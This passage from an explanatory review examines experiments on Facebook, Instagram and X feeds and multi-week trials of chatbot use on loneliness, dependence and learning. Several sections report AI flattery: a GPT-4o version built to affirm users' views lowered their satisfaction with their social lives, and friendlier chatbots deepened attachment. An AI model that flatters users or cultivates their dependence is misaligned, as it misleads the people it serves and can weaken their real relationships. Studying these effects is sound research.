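### Fewer falsehoods and no political adverts

Other experiments from the project removed material that people blame more directly. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, studied sources that had repeatedly published falsehoods. The misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu reports in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that such sources supplied 1.1 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw. For the most exposed 2.5 per cent of users, however, they supplied about 60 per cent of the political and social posts from pages and groups.

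The team removed these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months, which cut exposure by about 70 per cent. None of ten outcomes on either platform changed, including belief in false claims and trust in the media. The heaviest consumers, for whom removal should matter most, didn't change detectably either, but the estimates for them are less precise.

Rizoiu calls the study good science but doubts some of the conclusions people may draw from it. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it twice, so misleading sources they missed stayed in the feed. The average Facebook user also lost only about 3 of 250 posts a day.

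*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Researchers removed political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election and found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Parties had aimed most presidential adverts at their own supporters, so the adverts may have persuaded few people.

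All of these results describe the platforms of 2020. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, under pressure from TikTok. The Instagram experiment compared a chronological feed with a milder algorithm than the one users got a year later, and nobody can repeat it on the platform as it was.

### Leaving the platform

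Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) ran a more drastic test, removing the whole platform, in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day. The rest, the control group, were offered $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so that both groups experienced leaving. Over the following five weeks, the deactivation group used the platforms on about 83 per cent fewer days than the control group.

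People who left Facebook became 0.098 standard deviations worse at recognising recent news events, but may have become slightly better at telling true claims from false ones. They took less part in politics, mostly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. Turnout did not change, and the experiment ruled out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points.

Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 SD among those who left Facebook and 0.030 SD among those who left Instagram. Neither result met the researchers' standard for significance, which was stricter than usual because they tested eight main outcomes on each platform. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 16 tests of a treatment with no effect would produce about one false positive on average (16 × 0.05 = 0.8).

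Allcott and colleagues describe these effects as close to zero, which is a fair description of the effect on an individual. But they also report that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. If the Facebook estimate is right, five weeks off Facebook reversed about a year and a half of that growth.

Leaving Facebook also appeared to reduce net votes for Donald Trump, by the equivalent of 1.3 per cent of his voters switching to Joe Biden, but this estimate too narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. A shift that size could decide a close election, yet an experiment with almost 20,000 people could not establish whether it was real.

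Deactivation studies in other settings have had different results. In one, leaving Facebook before the 2018 midterms reduced polarisation on political issues by 0.10 SD. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe another in which leaving Facebook increased hostility towards other groups. The effects on mood are more consistent. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of the 2022 French presidential election, pools its result with earlier ones and estimates that leaving Facebook raises well-being by about 0.05 SD.

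These experiments provide little evidence about filter bubbles in particular, because someone who leaves Facebook loses relatives' photographs, local groups and much of their news as well as the ranking algorithm. The result also depends on what they do instead. In the 2020 study, people who left Facebook shifted about a quarter of their former Facebook time to Instagram, other social apps and news apps, and people who left Instagram shifted more than half of their Instagram time to other social apps.

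The volunteers were unusual too. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and about 1 in 530 were in the main analysis. The researchers weighted the results by party, education and other traits, but the study still leaves out people of every party who would not give up Facebook for $150.

### A comparison feed that changed

The ranking experiments used the ordinary feed as a comparison, but Meta changed that feed while the experiments were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed to 63 emergency "break-glass" measures that Meta introduced to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate set of Facebook data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent from 3 November.

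Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. Some of that protection came from temporary measures, but readers could easily conclude from the result that the ranking normally protects people from falsehoods.

A rough calculation suggests that the emergency measures explain between a fifth and a quarter of the difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share averaged 59 over the experiment's 91 days. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent for the last 51 days and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed would have averaged about 68 without them, still 32 per cent less than the chronological feed. The real fraction could be higher, because Bagchi and colleagues think a surge of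 election falsehoods may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

Guess and colleagues replied in a letter that *Science* published with the critique, Courthouse News reported. They had already said in their original paper that the results might differ under another ranking system. That caveat is reasonable, but readers can't tell from it that the ranking system changed partway through this experiment. According to *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, none of the project's original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. But in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) reject the wider charge that the academics let Meta control how they coded their variables.

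The criticism concerns what people saw and bears less directly on their attitudes. The chronological feed was compared with a ranked feed that Meta was filtering more strictly than usual, so the null result on polarisation may not hold for an ordinary month. Likewise, the experimental removal of untrustworthy sources added to Meta's own efforts to reduce them. But the emergency measures can hardly explain the deactivation results, because Meta restored the deactivated accounts on 4 November, a day after the start of the drop that Bagchi and colleagues found.

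### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without the platform's help. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed, which included posts from accounts they did not follow, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they were using, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 participants in the final survey, about 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

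Some people had to change feeds and others did not, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 stayed. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

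| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All views on policy and current events (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
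| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative by 0.12 SD on the overall index (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move somebody from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. For example, 25.2 per cent of people with the algorithm on thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those with it off. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any political outcome.

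Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their chronological feed and the feed ranked by the algorithm. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7 per cent of the chronological feed and 11.3 per cent of the ranked one. The ranked feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent) and of entertainment posts (51.6 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent). The share of conservative posts was also higher in the ranked feed, at 17.1 per cent compared with 14.6 per cent, while the share of liberal posts was one percentage point higher, at 33 per cent.

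The filter bubble claim predicts a different effect, in which each side sees more of its own material and hardens its views. On X, the algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent. It also promoted activists from each user's own side, which fits the claim better. But opinions moved in only one direction, and people became neither more loyal to their party nor more hostile to the other.

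The movement seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If Republicans moved right and Democrats stayed where they were, the parties' opinions moved further apart even though their supporters disliked each other no more than before, and a measure of affective polarisation would not detect that change.

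The result also doesn't show that anyone at X intended to make users more conservative. Elon Musk had bought the company the previous year, but Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found its algorithm favoured right-wing content before the purchase. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promotes whatever holds attention, and that in this setting such content happened to be conservative. The same design might favour the left in another country or year.

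### How much a null result rules out

It would be natural to suspect that switching the algorithm off had an effect that the experiment was too small to find. The group sizes allow a quick check. If two groups have n₁ and n₂ members, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between them, in SDs, is about

1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The margin of error is 0.11 SD for the groups of 580 and 626 people who started on the chronological feed, and 0.06 SD for the groups of 1,841 and 1,918 who started on the ranked feed. An estimate of zero in the smaller experiment would not have ruled out an effect of 0.10 SD, but the same estimate in the larger one would have. The null result came from the larger experiment, so a small sample doesn't explain it.

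The published margins are even narrower because the researchers adjusted for people's earlier answers and other characteristics. The estimated effect of switching off on the index of political views is +0.017 SD, and the reported significance level implies a margin of about 0.04. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been near −0.12, far outside that margin.

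The adjustment helps even more with partisanship and affective polarisation, which the researchers had measured beforehand. The effect of switching on was −0.004 SD, with an implied margin of error of roughly 0.035 SD, even though only about 1,200 people took part in that half of the study. This result rules out a rise of more than about 0.03 SD over seven weeks. Whether such a small rise would matter depends on whether it would continue after that, which the experiment can't show.

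The limit of 0.12 SD in Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook study is the same size as the shift on X that *Nature* published. Most of their individual estimates were much more precise, but ruling out effects of 0.12 SD or more is not enough to conclude that feeds have no politically interesting effects.

### What remained after the algorithm was off

Gauthier and colleagues look at whom people followed to explain why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed.

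The researchers then compared only chronological feeds, where any difference had to come from the accounts people followed and what those accounts posted. People the experiment had exposed to the algorithm had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched, so the algorithm had changed what people would see even with it turned off.

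Messing had raised the same possibility about Facebook's recommendations, and it makes the null result for Facebook's chronological feed less reassuring. The experiment changed only the order of posts, so participants kept the friends, pages and groups they had gathered over years of recommendations. A law requiring platforms to offer a chronological feed would have the same limitation for existing users.

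The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The experiment shows that the algorithm changed both whom people followed and what they thought, but not that the new accounts changed their opinions. The posts the algorithm showed people might have changed their views first, leading them to follow accounts they now agreed with.

The people in the two parts of the study also differed. Only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, which X users had to actively choose. These participants were better educated than the others, slightly older and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other and got similar results. But people who choose to avoid an algorithm may differ in ways no survey recorded, such as wanting control, and may react more strongly when given an algorithmic feed.

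An experiment with new users could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people a feed with or without the algorithm on the day they joined, then switch the algorithm off for half of those who had it. Everyone would start without a history, and researchers could measure the effects of introducing and removing the algorithm in the same kind of people.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

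A different ranking of posts on X changed affective polarisation, although X's own algorithm had not. For an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, the extension moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and up for others.

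People who saw fewer hostile posts warmed towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more cooled by a similar amount. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on polarisation in their own experiment, but they cite this result as evidence that a feed can have one.

The two results are compatible because the treatments differed. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of post, targeting one feeling. Switching on X's algorithm showed users more posts from activists, but also more entertainment and fewer news reports. Any effect on hostility may have been too small to detect or have cancelled out. The reranking experiment is good evidence that hostile posts change how people feel, but it can't show how much hostility X's own ranking adds, because the researchers chose the ranking themselves.

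The method may prove more important than the result, because the extension works on a live platform without the owner's permission and can increase exposure as well as reduce it. But the experiment lasted only ten days, and participants' friends still saw their usual feeds.

### Four reasons an experiment could miss a social effect

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that experiments like these, however large, cannot settle whether social media harms society. Each of their four reasons identifies a real problem, but someone determined to believe in the harm could also use it to dismiss any null result. A reason is a fair objection rather than an excuse if it leads to a prediction that could fail.

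One reason is hysteresis, which means that a system's present state depends on its history, so removing a cause may not undo its effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing the language app Duolingo by asking long-time users to stop for a week. The users would be about as fluent as before, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. All withdrawal studies have this weakness, including the deactivation experiments and the experiment in which Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts.

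If hysteresis is at work, switching a feature on can have an effect even when switching it off has none. Gauthier and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment that could have shown otherwise. This is the best evidence so far for any of the four reasons, though the doubt about people who had chosen the chronological feed still applies.

This point does not apply to every withdrawal study that found no effect. Reducing hostile posts made people warmer towards their opponents within ten days, so some effects of a feed are reversible. If there is hysteresis, new users of a platform should also respond more to a change than long-term users. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference by years since joining Facebook, though probably few of their participants were new to it.

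Effects may also change over time because of feedback. People who quit smoking become irritable and gain weight in the first weeks, so a two-week trial could make smoking look healthy. Short experiments on feeds could mislead in the same way, because feeds keep adapting to their users. The objection that an experiment was too short is testable if critics say in which direction the effect should change and how soon. Researchers can then run a longer experiment or measure the outcome at several points. No result could count against a claim that the harm always appears after the study ends.

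Spillover complicates the comparison between groups, because a participant with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through ranked feeds. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, about 1 in 10,000 American Facebook users took part, so almost everything participants saw came from people whose feeds had not changed.

Researchers have measured spillover on Facebook. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment on the day of the 2010 congressional elections, in which researchers randomised messages that encouraged 61 million users to vote. The messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and indirectly led another 280,000 to vote through their close friends.

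The direct effect was only about 1 vote for every 1,000 people. That is far too small for the deactivation study to have detected, since it could rule out only changes in turnout above 1.6 points. But the spillover in 2010 added to a direct effect in the same direction, so it doesn't show that a feature with no effect on its users can have a large effect on their friends. To test for that, researchers would have to assign whole groups of friends to the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no experiment on social media that had done so.

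Their broadest reason is that a society is more than the sum of its members. They compare it to a power grid. If engineers raise the load on a few randomly chosen substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails. If they raise it on many, the whole grid may fail, including the substations they left alone. In both cases the treated and untreated substations end up alike, so comparing them would not reveal the danger.

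X could plausibly affect people who don't use it. In Science Media Centre Spain's article, the philosopher Belén Laspra notes that about 21 per cent of American adults say they use X, but journalists and politicians are heavily represented among them. If the algorithm changes what reporters consider important, people who have never opened X may read different news. Comparing two groups of X users would not detect this effect.

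This reason is the most likely to make the claim unfalsifiable. It explains why an experiment on individuals might find nothing, but it is not evidence that a collective harm exists. A collective response could also weaken an individual effect. For instance, if X's algorithm moves some users to the right, their opponents may organise in reply.

Evidence about whole societies can test the idea, but so far it is mixed. Boxell and colleagues found that polarisation did not rise faster in countries where internet use grew faster, while several natural experiments found that internet access made people more hostile or less trusting. Bak-Coleman and colleagues rely on the natural experiments, which is reasonable if they would also count a null result from the same method against their view. Someone who believes that ranked feeds polarise whole communities could predict how much polarisation would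 fall if every user in a randomly chosen set of towns got a chronological feed for two years. If it fell no faster there than elsewhere, ranked feeds might still have caused polarisation that persisted after they were removed (hysteresis), so the test would be more convincing in towns where most people had not yet joined the platform.

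## Trials of AI use lasting weeks

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X changed or removed something people already used. Trials of AI can also introduce something new, by giving people a chatbot to talk to every day for several weeks. Most of these trials test the dependence claim by measuring loneliness, attachment and contact with other people. A few test part of the claim about epistemic decline by letting students practise with AI and then examining them without it.

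### A companion, a word game or a stranger

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. At the end, the two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. Only 78 people in one group and 77 in the other finished, so the margin of error was about 0.31 SD. The result therefore counts against a large effect on loneliness but not against one of 0.1 SD.

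After one and two weeks, the chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to, scoring about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 in the other group. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the stronger wish as a desire to connect with other people, but participants were not asked whose company they wanted, so more time with Replika might also have satisfied it.

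Four weeks after the trial, 65 people in each group answered a question about which activity had become a habit. Of the Wordle players, 40 had carried on for at least a few days and 26 were still playing. Of the Replika users, 14 had carried on and 6 were still chatting. This is evidence against the idea that companion apps are habit-forming for most people who try them. It is weaker evidence about people who download one because they are lonely, and Wordle is a demanding standard because it is a well-known daily habit.

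In Li (2025), *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting every day with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting with another first-year student picked at random, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to the University of British Columbia's press release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by about 9 per cent, 404 Media reports in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam left students in a better mood than writing in a journal did.

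Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li thinks what was missing may be the chance to give care as well as receive it, and the students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. But the human pairs also had other advantages. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and that a third of the students in this group exchanged contact details at the end. The prospect of making a friend or being invited to a study group could make someone less lonely, whatever the messages say.

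### What the comparison decides

Teams studying the same chatbot can correctly reach different conclusions if they compare it with different activities. Suppose that over three weeks, loneliness scores fall by 1 point among people who do nothing, by 3 points among people who play a game or talk to a chatbot, and by 5 points among people who text a stranger. A team that compares the chatbot with doing nothing will report that it reduces loneliness. A second team that compares it with the game will find no effect, and a third that compares it with texting a stranger will find it less effective.

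Comparing people who use a chatbot with people given no activity measures the effect of everything that comes with the chatbot, including a daily routine, the researchers' attention and the hope of feeling better. That helps somebody decide whether to try an app, but it doesn't show that the conversations caused the effect. A game also provides a routine and some attention, so comparing the chatbot with a game comes closer to measuring what the conversations add. But the game may have its own effects. If ten minutes of Wordle replaced a phone call to a friend, a chatbot that replaced the same call would look harmless.

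Comparing a chatbot with a person shows whether the chatbot can replace human contact. That matters mainly for users who would otherwise have talked to somebody. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist and senior author on the student trial, told UBC that AI companions might still be valuable to more isolated people, such as the elderly.

Results also depend on when researchers measure loneliness. De Freitas reports that in his own experiments, an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. He measured how lonely people felt around the time of the conversation, and the relief did not build up over a week of daily use. Li's students also felt better straight after talking to Sam. Despite their apparent conflict, both results are consistent with a chatbot comforting people for a while without making their lives less lonely.

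### Friendlier and more flattering chatbots

Other researchers compare one version of a chatbot with another. This is the best way to find out whether a company's design choices matter, though it can't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

The largest of these trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version that behaved more or less like a friend. They made these versions by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations, or subtracting it. The friendlier versions joked, claimed experiences of their own and showed an interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal.

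People found the friendly versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation but only 4 in the twentieth. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the friendly versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Attachment was strongest with a moderately friendly chatbot, and the typical model released in 2025 was only somewhat less friendly.

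Friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 SD) or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (−0.02 to 0.10 SD). These null results are much more informative than Guingrich and Graziano's because they are consistent only with very small effects of friendliness over a month.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but were sadder to leave it, which they regard as a sign of developing dependency. They found this pattern in 23 per cent of participants, and estimate that giving 23 people a friendly version instead of a cold one produces one extra case. But sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people knew that their daily conversations would soon end. Someone who felt a little sad at the end of a month-long project would show the same pattern without being dependent.

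*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of AI flattery with 1,364 American adults. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. One group used a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, another used a neutral version, and the third used one that challenged them. A fourth group had no conversations. People with the affirming version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. They did not spend detectably less time with others.

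This is better evidence for the dependence claim than an audit of flattery, because it shows a change in how people feel about their friends and families. The evidence is still modest, because satisfaction was an exploratory measure and the flattery did not detectably change one of the main outcomes, how well participants felt other people understood them. The main comparisons are with the neutral chatbot, so they don't show that a flattering chatbot is worse than no chatbot. The title's finding about effort comes from a separate experiment, in which people had one conversation and then predicted how hard it would be to make a friend, partner or relative understand them.

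Tailoring, Pariser's original worry, has had little effect in these trials. Kirk and colleagues gave some of the chatbots access to earlier conversations, which made people see the chatbots as slightly more like a friend but did not affect people's health. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had no information about the user, one had access to the previous days' conversations, and one had a summary of a long questionnaire the user had filled in. How close people felt to the chatbot changed mainly with repeated use, not with tailoring, although tailoring did affect how they sought advice and what they disclosed. Five days is too short to test how tailoring would affect people who had confided in a chatbot for years.

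### Minutes that nobody assigned

The often-quoted finding that heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the trial that accompanied OpenAI and MIT's analysis of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything they liked.

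But participants decided how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores. That adjustment can't account for events during the month, such as an injury that kept someone at home.

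The link between daily use and loneliness is therefore a correlation, like those from surveys of companion users, although it comes from a randomised trial. Fang and colleagues write in their abstract that daily use "correlated with" loneliness, but in a results heading they write that it "impacts" loneliness. Readers could easily assume that the randomisation supports this causal claim.

The comparison between voice and text has a less obvious problem. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, and people who typed did so for 4.4. Because people were assigned to voice or text at random, this difference shows that a company can lengthen conversations by changing how a chatbot speaks. Fang and colleagues found that voice users were slightly less lonely than people who typed, but they adjusted for minutes of use, which the choice of voice or text had itself affected. In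 effect, they compared people who used the chatbot for equally long.

Adjusting for conversation length could mislead. Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness but adds two minutes to everyone's conversations, and lonelier people talk longer. Someone who would have typed for four minutes speaks for six instead. The adjustment matches this person with someone who typed for six minutes and was probably lonelier to begin with, so voice appears to reduce loneliness. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they talked, would avoid the problem.

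Guingrich and Graziano's trial also reports another correlation that could be mistaken for an experimental result. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a larger effect on their relationships. The researchers describe this as a key mechanism and a possible cause for concern, but they didn't assign anyone to see Replika as humanlike, and people who saw it that way mostly said the effect was good. The link also appeared, more weakly, in the word-game group, so part of it may come from people who give high ratings to everything.

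### Two weeks without AI

Researchers could test whether heavy chatbot use causes loneliness by assigning people to 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day. They can also take the chatbot away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether anyone had used ChatGPT on another device.

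Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but working time, mood and general well-being did not change detectably. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT as they normally would. Trials of companion chatbots would not detect this route to loneliness, in which a chatbot replaces the small requests that bring people into contact.

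The trial also helps test whether Fang and colleagues' correlation is causal. If longer daily use makes people lonelier, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern, but this is only weak evidence against a causal link, because their reported significance level implies a margin of error of about 0.09 SD, nearly as large as the effect of stopping itself. People who had used ChatGPT for more months or years benefited more, but people who signed up early may differ from others in many ways.

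There are good reasons to replicate the study. The confidence interval for loneliness runs from roughly −0.19 to −0.01 SD, which almost reaches zero. Participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel less lonely. Dropout also differed between the groups. In the 14-day group, whose members earned an $80 bonus for complying, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group, who earned less than $6. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they corrected for this, but no correction can account for unrecorded reasons for leaving.

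Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD, although records from the participants who shared them showed no detectable difference in ChatGPT use. Perhaps people kept the habit of asking others after the break ended. More participants had dropped out by then, which makes the result harder to trust. The experiment on X also suggests that the effect of stopping may not be the reverse of the effect of starting.

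### Practising with AI and taking the test alone

Classroom trials can measure the outcome more directly, since a mathematics test doesn't depend on how students say they feel. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils practised problems and sat an exam without notes or computers. The researchers randomly assigned each class one of three kinds of help during practice. Two of these used GPT-4. "GPT Base" was much like ordinary ChatGPT, while "GPT Tutor" was instructed to give hints without giving away the answer.

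| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes only | Exam score, compared with books and notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

The percentages are relative. If pupils with only books and notes averaged 30 out of 100 in the exam, a 17 per cent fall would lower the average to about 25. Pupils who had used GPT Base did not realise that they had learned less, so a survey of these users would have missed the harm.

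To solve an unfamiliar problem, a pupil must recognise what kind it is, choose a method, carry it out and notice mistakes. An assistant that gives the answer does all of this, and the pupil practises only copying. A hint might supply the method and leave the rest to the pupil. Many pupils with GPT Base asked for the answer. People in the fractions experiment chose whether to ask for hints or answers, but Bastani and colleagues assigned the kind of help, so more diligent pupils could not pick the hints.

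The two versions also differed in accuracy. GPT Base solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, whereas the researchers gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes. Some of the harm may have come from wrong answers, which today's models would rarely give on school mathematics. Testing a version that gave correct answers without hints would separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of giving answers instead of hints. More accurate answers might even make copying more tempting.

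Pupils who practised with GPT Tutor solved more than twice as many problems as pupils who used their books, but did no better in the exam afterwards. A school that judged the tutor by completed homework would greatly overestimate what pupils had learned.

A smaller British trial compared AI with human tutors among 165 pupils in five secondary schools. Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi reported it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, published in December 2025. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and approved about three-quarters with little or no change. Pupils helped by the supervised AI then solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils helped by human tutors alone. A trial this small can't establish that the AI was better. It also tested an AI under constant supervision, which is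 very different from a pupil using a chatbot alone at home.

Neither trial shows whether years of AI help would weaken a pupil's ability to reason. Bastani and colleagues' exams came straight after practice, so they measured what pupils learned in that session. An exam several months later, on material that pupils had studied without AI, would better test lasting decline.

### People and effects that the trials miss

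These trials include almost none of the heaviest users. The participant who used the chatbot most in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over four weeks. Allan Brooks, the recruiter who came to believe in a new kind of mathematics, spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks. Researchers could not ethically assign anyone to use a chatbot that much, but they could offer very heavy users help to cut down and randomize who gets it first.

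People who have never used AI are becoming hard to find. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used it for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. If ordinary chatbot use had already changed how they related to other people, a trial that assigned them a few more minutes a day would reveal little of that change. Guingrich and Graziano followed up after only four weeks and Zhao and colleagues after two, so neither team could tell whether a small change in loneliness would fade or grow over several years.

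The companion trials also assigned individuals, whose friends, relatives and colleagues carried on as before. This matters because Zhao and colleagues' explanation involves other people. When a participant asked a colleague for ideas, the colleague also gained a conversation, a benefit the trial did not count. If everyone in an office consults a chatbot, someone who gives it up may find that colleagues are no longer used to being asked for ideas. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes, which at least captures how pupils affect one another. Researchers could likewise assign whole university halls or workplaces and measure loneliness among everyone there, including people who never use a chatbot.

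## Why reviews of the same evidence disagree

Most people who want to know whether feeds or chatbots do harm will read a review of the research, not the trials and surveys. But reviews also disagree, even when they draw on many of the same studies. Three well-known reviews of digital media and politics seem to reach different conclusions, and much of the difference comes from what each one counted.

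### Three reviews and what they counted

The Reuters Institute's 2022 literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. It concluded that search engines and social media generally lead people to slightly more varied news, and that only 6 to 8 per cent of the British public are in a politically partisan echo chamber.

The other two are systematic reviews, in which researchers search databases by fixed rules and sort what they find. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles. Most of the relevant ones linked digital media use to more polarisation and less trust in institutions, but also to more political participation. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classifies 76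 of its 129 studies as supporting the existence of echo chambers, 27 as mixed and 26 as offering little or no support.

The Reuters Institute uses the strictest definition of an echo chamber, which is an enclosed media space that both amplifies a message and shields it from rebuttal. Someone who reads only partisan websites but watches the BBC news is not in one. A study of a single platform therefore cannot show that anyone is in an echo chamber, however one-sided their feed is. In one survey the institute relies on, about 2 per cent of British people used only left-leaning news sources and about 5 per cent used only right-leaning ones.

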